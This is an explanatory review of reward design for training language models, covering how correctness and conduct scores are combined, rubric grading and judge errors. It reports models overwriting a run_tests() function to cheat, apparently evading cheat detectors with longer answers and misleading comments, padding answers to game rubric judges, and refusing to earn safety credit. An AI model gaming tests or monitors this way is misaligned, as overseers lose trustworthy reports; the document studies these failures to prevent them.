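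Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version without the external biology filters that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model.

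## Reasoning models: a checked answer plus a separate score for conduct

OpenAI's two methods use models to judge both helpfulness and safety. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so only conduct needs a judge. Developers have relied heavily on these checks to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

### How DeepSeek scored R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with two rewards that needed no judge. The accuracy reward compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The format reward, weighted equally, checked that the model put its reasoning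 between the right markers. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

R1 itself also had to answer ordinary requests, and no program can check those answers, so DeepSeek added a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

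| Type of prompt | Source of the main reward | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and logic | A program | The final answer |
| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | The final summary, without the working |
| General, from the safety set | Safety model | The whole response, with the working |

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. The safety model learned from "safe" and "unsafe" labels on answers to 106,000 prompts. Guo and colleagues left the reasoning out of the helpfulness score to interfere with that reasoning as little as possible. They included it in the safety score because harmful material can appear there too. A possible drawback is that a policy can raise such a score by leaving suspicious passages out of its reasoning without changing its conduct.

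Each general prompt belonged to one of the two sets, so no answer received both scores and DeepSeek did not have to weight them against each other. But a harmful answer to a prompt from the helpfulness set was not penalized for the harm, whereas Llama 2's rule switched to the safety score when that score was very low. Mathematics and coding prompts had no conduct score, so a program that passed the tests by special-casing them earned the full accuracy reward.

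### A rising reward and falling performance

The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness and safety models only in the final 400. They warn that more steps with these rewards can lead to reward hacking. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows that when they trained with the helpfulness model, the scores it gave kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They attribute this to biases in the helpfulness model.

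The separate correctness check exposed the problem, because the helpfulness score alone would have looked like steady progress. The paper reports no similar hacking of the safety model, but this is weak evidence that the safety model was sound, since safety has no independent test, like a programming contest, that would reveal a false gain.

The final stage as a whole raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, and its AIME score from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates the improvement, because a language model judges that test and DeepSeek had used the test's judging format to produce the comparisons for its helpfulness model.

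Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, found that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. Neither assessment isolates the effect of the reward design.

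### Scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest. For R1 the group had 16 answers. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 give advantages of about 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

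Developers who have several scores usually add them and then compute the advantage of the total. In *GDPO*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that this loses information. If a group has two answers with totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −1 and +1. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size.

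The paper proposes GDPO, which computes an advantage for each score separately and then adds the advantages. The table shows both orders applied to a task score T and an ethics score E.

| First answer | Second answer | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0, E = 0 | T = 1, E = 0 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| T = 0, E = 0 | T = 1, E = 1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| T = 1, E = 0 | T = 0, E = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

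The paper uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2. In the first row, the second answer could be a program that cheats to pass the tests. Adding the scores first makes training reinforce that program as strongly as the honest success in the second row. GDPO reinforces the honest success twice as strongly as the cheating program. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger.

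GDPO does not help in the third row, where a successful cheat is compared with an honest failure. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that it does better with larger groups. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in an example where three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one quality and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that each answer totals 1. The advantages for each quality are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they add up to zero when weighted equally.

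Normalising the scores separately also changes the size of the penalty for a violation. Suppose eight of 16 answers pass the tests, and one of those eight cheats.

| Answer | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Honest failure | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Cheating pass | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GDPO scores the lone cheat much lower than an honest failure, as a developer would want. But the deduction for cheating shrinks as cheating becomes more common, even if the developer doesn't change any weights. With one cheat in 16, the ethics score lowers that cheat's advantage by 3.87. With 12 cheats in 16, it lowers each one's advantage by only 0.58. GDPO therefore discourages a new form of misconduct more strongly than an established one.

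### What GDPO gained

None of the paper's experiments includes an ethics score. In the first, small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Simply not dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes a total reward of 1 from a total of 2, but when the researchers tried it, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

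Another experiment rewarded correct mathematics and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO thus avoided most of the accuracy loss seen with GRPO, while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

Models trained with either method learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell as they did so. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to maximise whichever score is easier, almost regardless of the weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. A gate that gave credit for short answers only when they were correct worked better. With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but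 it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A model can often earn the harmlessness score easily by refusing, as Bai and colleagues found with their early assistant. But it would be a mistake to apply the same gate to conduct, giving an answer ethical credit only when it is correct. An honest fix would then earn 2, a successful cheat 1 and an honest failure 0. The reverse gate, which gives task credit only when the conduct is acceptable, gives 2 to the honest fix, 1 to the honest failure and 0 to the cheat. It also avoids the tie between cheating and refusing that multiplying the scores creates. However, it doesn't stop a model from settling for refusals, which would earn 1 every time.

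### Dropping answers on which the scores disagree

With GDPO, a high advantage on one score can still cancel a low one on the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, proposed leaving such answers out of the update. The strict version of their method drops any answer whose advantages have opposite signs. The milder version computes

consistency = |w₁A₁ + w₂A₂| / (|w₁A₁| + |w₂A₂|)

and drops the answer if the result is at or below a threshold, such as 0.8. With equal weights, an answer with advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness has a consistency of 0.11 and goes. An answer with +1 and −0.1 has 0.82 and stays. Prompts that lose many answers also get a smaller update.

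Unlike the GDPO paper, this one tests helpfulness and harmlessness, on two small models.

| Training method | Average score, Llama 3.2 3B | Average score, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.756 | 5.425 |
| GDPO | 5.760 | 5.600 |
| GD²PO, strict | 5.808 | 5.703 |
| GD²PO, milder | 5.779 | 5.667 |

For Qwen, the strict version beat GDPO on both scores and on all three sets of test prompts. However, the policies had trained on the same reward models that graded these answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit those models would also score well. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs for this experiment.

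The researchers also tracked how often the two advantages had opposite signs. These conflicts were often concentrated in one phase of training in the tool-calling task, but those between helpfulness and harmlessness continued throughout.

Dropping these answers is a serious problem for an ethics score. A detailed answer to a dangerous request is above average on helpfulness and below average on harmlessness, so the strict rule removes it and the model gets no direct signal to avoid it. The rule removes cheats that pass the tests for the same reason. The model can still learn from the remaining answers, such as honest successes, but it learns least from the cases the second score was meant to address.

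### When one score improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how each score changes when training maximises a combination of them. They call it interference when one score falls clearly from its peak while another improves. They compared their own way of combining scores with nine existing ones, including a plain weighted sum and a multiplier method like that of Safe RLHF.

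In their main experiment, they rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly, showing clear steps and being brief. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the score that fell in all 19. To check whether unstable training was the cause, they also trained one model on accuracy alone.

| Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Average length in tokens |
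|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 505 |
| Accuracy, clarity and brevity | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 113 |

Most of the fall therefore came from training on the three scores together. The model mattered more than the formula. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used a newer Qwen3 model with the plain weighted sum.

Lu and Jiang prove that a small update raises a score if that score has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that answers that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Suppose one answer in ten is correct but breaks a rule, and five of the nine wrong answers keep the rule. With R = T + E, the correct answer earns 1 against an average of 0.6, so it becomes more likely. With R = T + 2E, it still earns 1, but the average rises to 1.1, so it becomes less likely. The result describes a single step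 and does not explain why accuracy in the mathematics runs fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative.

Their own method raises a score's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. At its highest setting, it raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% but somewhat reduced brevity. It could slow a gradual decline but not stop a sudden one.

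We can learn little about ethics from these findings, although one of the six datasets included a harmlessness score. That score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, so it would miss a response that politely complied with a dangerous request. The score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training. Since it had almost no room to rise and did not fall, the experiment could not show whether harmlessness conflicts with other aims. Lu and Jiang's method still raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until it made up about 70% of the total, with no effect on the score. With such a score, GDPO would divide by a tiny standard deviation and turn differences between 0.9990 and 0.9992 into full-sized advantages, so the policy would learn from noise.

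### Coding models that cheat on their tests

A checked answer is only as reliable as the check. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by attempting sabotage. A developer who cannot make the tests cheat-proof can add a conduct flag, a yes-or-no score for whether the model cheated to get its answer.

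The study *Steering RL Training* compared two ways to use such a flag. Qwen3 4B, a small language model, attempted programming problems and earned a reward if a function called run_tests() reported success. The prompt named the function but didn't mention that the model could replace it by writing its own version. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it cheated in 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

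The first remedy was a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. The second removed flagged answers from the group before computing advantages. Suppose a group has one honest pass, one cheat and two honest failures, and only the cheat is flagged.

| Answer | Advantage without a flag | With a penalty | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Cheat | +1 | −0.58 | None |
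| Each honest failure | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas removal only stops rewarding it. With an exact flag, both worked, reducing cheating to nearly 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with removal. The remaining cheating probably arose because the flag did not cover answers that replaced the tests but were also correct. Removal left these answers in the group, where they earned the full reward, and the model kept replacing tests more often.

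Both groups of models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The study does not explain this gain, but it shows that a conduct score need not reduce correctness.

### How accurate the flag has to be

Nobody has an exact flag outside an experiment, so the researchers also tried three less accurate kinds, with three training runs for each setting. The first was the exact flag with 10% or 30% of its outputs flipped at random. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The third used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge.

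The probe was right about 80% of the time during training with the penalty, and cheating stayed at 0%. With removal instead of a penalty, cheating took over in one of three runs. The judge was right only about half the time. Its penalty still protected against cheating, but with removal, cheating took over in two of three runs. Across all the flags, more than 20% of answers were cheats in four runs with removal and one run with a penalty.

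A detector's accuracy alone did not predict how much a model would cheat. A penalty based on the 90% accurate flag left an average of 15% cheating, because one of its three runs failed, while the less accurate probe left none. With so few runs, chance could explain that difference. A better explanation for the judge's results is that accuracy counts missed cheats and false alarms together. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of cheats, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. If ten of 100 answers are cheats, a judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 49 honest answers is 50% accurate, even though it misses one cheat.

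False alarms damage the task score instead. Models trained with less accurate flags solved fewer problems, and the correlation between flag accuracy and problems solved was 0.75 for the penalty and 0.83 for removal. At equal accuracy, models trained with removal solved slightly more problems (2.3 percentage points) than those trained with the penalty. This fits how the two remedies treat a wrongly flagged honest failure. Removal wastes one answer, but the penalty scores it −1, which is lower than the 0 that a caught cheat receives.

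Either remedy can fail if the flag misses cheats. Under the penalty, a cheat earns 0 if flagged and 1 if missed. Suppose the average reward is 0.2. If the flag catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.1 on average and becomes less common. If it catches 70%, cheating earns 0.3 and becomes more common. Doubling the penalty would lower that to −0.4, but it would also double the harm each time an honest answer is flagged by mistake. Removal can fail when too many answers are flagged. In one run, the probe removed more than half of the answers, and the cheats it missed then made up most of what the model learned from.

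The policy can also learn to evade the flag. In runs where cheating took over, the flag's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one run, answers grew much longer, and the judge was known to be less accurate on long answers. In another, the model seemed to add more comments that misdescribed its code. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because few runs failed. They also switched off the model's reasoning mode to save money, and leave open whether a model that reasons before it answers would evade a flag sooner.

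## Rubric grading and how models game it

A conduct flag suits coding because a program can detect whether a model replaced its tests. No program can check what an assistant advises a worried patient or how it delivers that advice. For such tasks, developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. OpenAI's rule-based rewards apply one set of propositions to every answer, while a rubric's criteria are usually written for a single prompt. A rubric can cover both correctness and ethics, but developers usually add the scores for all the criteria into one number for training.

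### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for more than 40,000 medical and science questions, guided by a reference answer to each. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

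One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending a safe first dose. An important criterion is explaining why the doctor should start with only part of the full amount.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, checked each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

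r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for avoiding them. They also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed sum.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO. In one comparison on HealthBench, a medical test, it scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had no rubric and 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians. Model-written rubrics can therefore work about as well for training as experts' rubrics, at least when the model writing them has a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the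 training answers and the main tests, so the scores may be inflated.

Ethics played little part in this training, with medical ethics making up 1.9% of the medical questions. Removing all pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to write useful pitfalls because they must predict how another model will fail.

### HealthBench mixes accuracy with conduct

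OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes the benchmark as having 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

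Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Several of these cover conduct, though none is called ethics. For example, clearly telling someone to go to an emergency department is both correct medicine and part of a duty of care, as is asking for missing information before giving advice. The overall score adds the conduct criteria to the factual ones, so a model can make up for points lost through careless conduct by including more facts.

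One part of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, makes it possible to check for this. It applies 34 criteria to 3,671 of the conversations. The criteria cover critical behaviour such as emergency referrals, and several physicians validated them.

### When other points make up for pressuring a patient

Suppose a patient is unsure about having an operation. A rubric gives 5 points for recommending the right treatment, 3 for explaining the risks and 2 for describing the alternatives. It deducts 4 points if the answer pressures the patient, for instance by exaggerating the danger of waiting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for a rubric with penalties:

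R = (points earned − penalties) / (sum of the positive weights),

with results below 0 raised to 0.

An answer that meets every positive criterion but pressures the patient scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.6. A considerate answer that misses the 5-point criterion scores (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. Training therefore favours the answer that pressures the patient. Gunjal and colleagues' formula would give the same answers 0.71 and 0.64 if avoiding pressure earned 4 points. GRPO would treat the two sets of scores alike, because they differ only in their scale and starting point.

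A penalty above 5 would reverse this ranking. But if the considerate answer met only the 2-point criterion, the penalty would have to be above 8.

Grouping criteria limits how much meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method in which a group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Avoiding the penalty counts as a criterion worth 4 points, which brings the total to 14.

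| Rule | Complete answer that pressures the patient | Considerate answer that misses the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "No pressure" grouped with the treatment | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "No pressure" grouped with risks and alternatives | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| All four criteria in one group | 0 | 0 |
| Gate that cancels the score for pressure | 0 | 0.5 |

The result depends on which criteria share a group, and that choice is partly moral. A gate ranks the considerate answer higher, which seems right for an operation that can wait. But if the 5-point criterion is sending someone with a heart attack to hospital, the patient could die by following the considerate answer, and it should not win merely because it is polite. The rubric then needs a gate on that criterion too.

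### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge gives it credit for criteria it has not met. It can also meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training, graded the answers.

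Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked for errors by the judge by looking at the criteria it had just begun to credit. They calculated the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

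Most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training therefore came from the weaker judge wrongly giving credit. In 36% of these errors, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the judge treated an unstated point as stated, and in the rest it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in similar proportions. The judges graded all of a prompt's criteria in one call, which could also cause halo effects.

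Fan and Yoon (2026) tested for false credit more directly in *MetaRubric*. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that met it and leaving only general statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it full credit. A criterion about asking for a patient's consent could fail in the same way if the judge credited an answer for stating that consent is important.

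The other problem remained even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

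The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content had 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. This explanation rests on correlations, and each setup had only one training run.

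None of these criteria formed a separate ethics score. The closest were safety criteria, many of which rewarded disclaimers. A policy can satisfy those by adding the same warning to every answer, whether or not the warning helps the person who asked.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same problem in *Rubric Dropout*, using questions from outside the training data. The questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, which asks about academic research. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B.

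On HealthBench-Hard, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A merely stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout, so the fall is reasonable evidence that the answers got worse. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

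To make such shortcuts less reliable, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some of each rubric's criteria at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so they could be compared fairly. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, along with the peak from the run without dropout.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
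|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| None, best point in training | 31.2% | 67.5% |

Dropout helped, but training without it and stopping at the best point would have helped more, particularly on ResearchQA. Finding that point takes repeated grading by the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

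Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less work to measure. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Dropping similar criteria together improved results further. If two criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time when they are dropped as a block. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers lowered the HealthBench-Hard score to 27.0%, possibly because the policy was already learning to exploit those criteria.

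Dropout would not solve the problem in the patient example. Yang and colleagues prove that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, so the answer that pressures the patient would still be ahead on average. The study did not score ethics separately. At the end of training, dropping half the criteria had raised the pass rate for context awareness from 31.3% to 44.0%, but the rate for communication had barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.9%.

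### Is the weighted sum at fault?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the preference for longer but worse answers to gaps in the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes it more to adding up the criteria. The paper measures quality as "appropriateness", the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the policy never trained on. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, while a different model supplied the training rewards.

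After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

An experiment before training showed how the reward encouraged this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about a point, so only the 7.3-point increase is clearly larger than noise.

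The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
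| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying urgent care. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, so most of the gain came from scoring the criteria in groups.

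The weighted sum causes part of the loss, since grouping helped even with identical criteria. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. It still adds points across groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Gaps in the rubric probably explain some of the remaining loss, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued. The untrained model is also an imperfect standard, because its answers were cautious and met few of the detailed requirements.

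The physicians' criteria come closest to ethics in these three experiments because they include whether the answer took proper care of the patient, but they still mix conduct with medical judgement. The paper reports no separate result for honesty or respect for a patient's choice, so the experiment doesn't show how training would affect those qualities.

### Finding gaps before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it. One example answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It got full marks because the original rubric checked only the name of the capital.

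Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The gain on the safety set was smaller, from 89.9% to 91.6%. In principle, this process could find a complete answer that pressures a patient, but it would add a rule against pressure only if the quality judge considered pressure a serious flaw. The method therefore depends on that judge's moral standards.

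MetaRubric addresses errors by the judge instead. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's final score. An answer that only mentions the importance of consent should therefore fail on content, but a judge that mistakes general remarks for the required action could make the same error in all three scores.

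### Why scoring one quality can harm another

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers jobs with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argued that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the tested skills.

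In the main version of their model, the worker's cost depends on total attention across tasks. Raising the pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measurable task should be. The best contract can be a fixed wage even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this argument to the rewards of AI systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, later developed it into a formal model. The AI system divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities. Quality i has a true value wᵢ and, if it is scored, a reward weight rᵢ. The system behaves as if its weights were

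λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the scores drive its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality never receives more effort than it ideally should, and usually receives less.

Suppose correctness and consideration both have a true value of 1, but only correctness is scored, with a reward weight of 1. If λ is 0.8, the system gives correctness a weight of 1 and consideration a weight of 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, correctness gets 96% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. Halving the reward weight for correctness only lowers its share to 90%.

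This example also contradicts the paper's claim that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. Correctness now has a reward weight of 0.5 and a true value of 1, but it still gets far too much effort because consideration earns no reward.

The economic argument applies only partly to training. A language model earns no wage and does not get tired, and Wang and Huang claim only that it behaves as if it were dividing up effort. Their proof assumes that work on one quality does not improve another, which is often false. In the dropout study, the stronger judge's score rose along with the training score for about 240 steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on writing rubrics raised appropriateness by 16 points. The argument fits the later stages of training better, when the policy has made the easy improvements and further points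 come from padding or false credit.

Teachers on a fixed salary still teach, but a fixed wage has no useful equivalent in training because a policy that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result from penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. A strong enough penalty protected appropriateness, but only by stopping nearly all learning.

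Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict competing activities when they can't measure performance well. This idea carries over more easily, because a gate can forbid pressuring patients even if nobody can score how considerate an answer is, provided that the judge can recognise pressure.

### Does moral quality fit a checklist?

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most direct attempt to write rubrics for moral reasoning. Its criteria cover 1,000 dilemmas and come from 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of whom have doctorates. In some dilemmas, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent has to decide for itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children.

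An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed them. Weights run from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical requirement. The 23,018 criteria fall into five categories.

| What the criteria cover | Share of criteria | Criteria satisfied, average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Weighing them against each other logically | 24.2% | 47.9% |
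| Giving helpful guidance | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The models did best at avoiding harm. But a model satisfies a negatively weighted criterion by not doing what the criterion describes, so reasoning that leaves a lot out can still score well on such criteria.

Scores on these rubrics correlated only weakly with results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference, with correlations ranging from −0.245 to 0.216. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to solve harder mathematics problems will also reason better about dilemmas. The evidence is limited, because with only 14 models a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a measured correlation of about 0.2. For closed models, also, only summaries of the reasoning were available to grade.

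Two results support using checklists as rubrics. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed well on which criteria each answer met, with a kappa of 0.75. In a test on 30 dilemmas, good essays that reached opposite conclusions also received similar rubric scores, 0.53 and 0.55. People can therefore agree on what a careful answer should consider even when they disagree about what to do. The criteria still depend on moral theory, so *MoReBench* has a separate set of 150 dilemmas with rubrics for five theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

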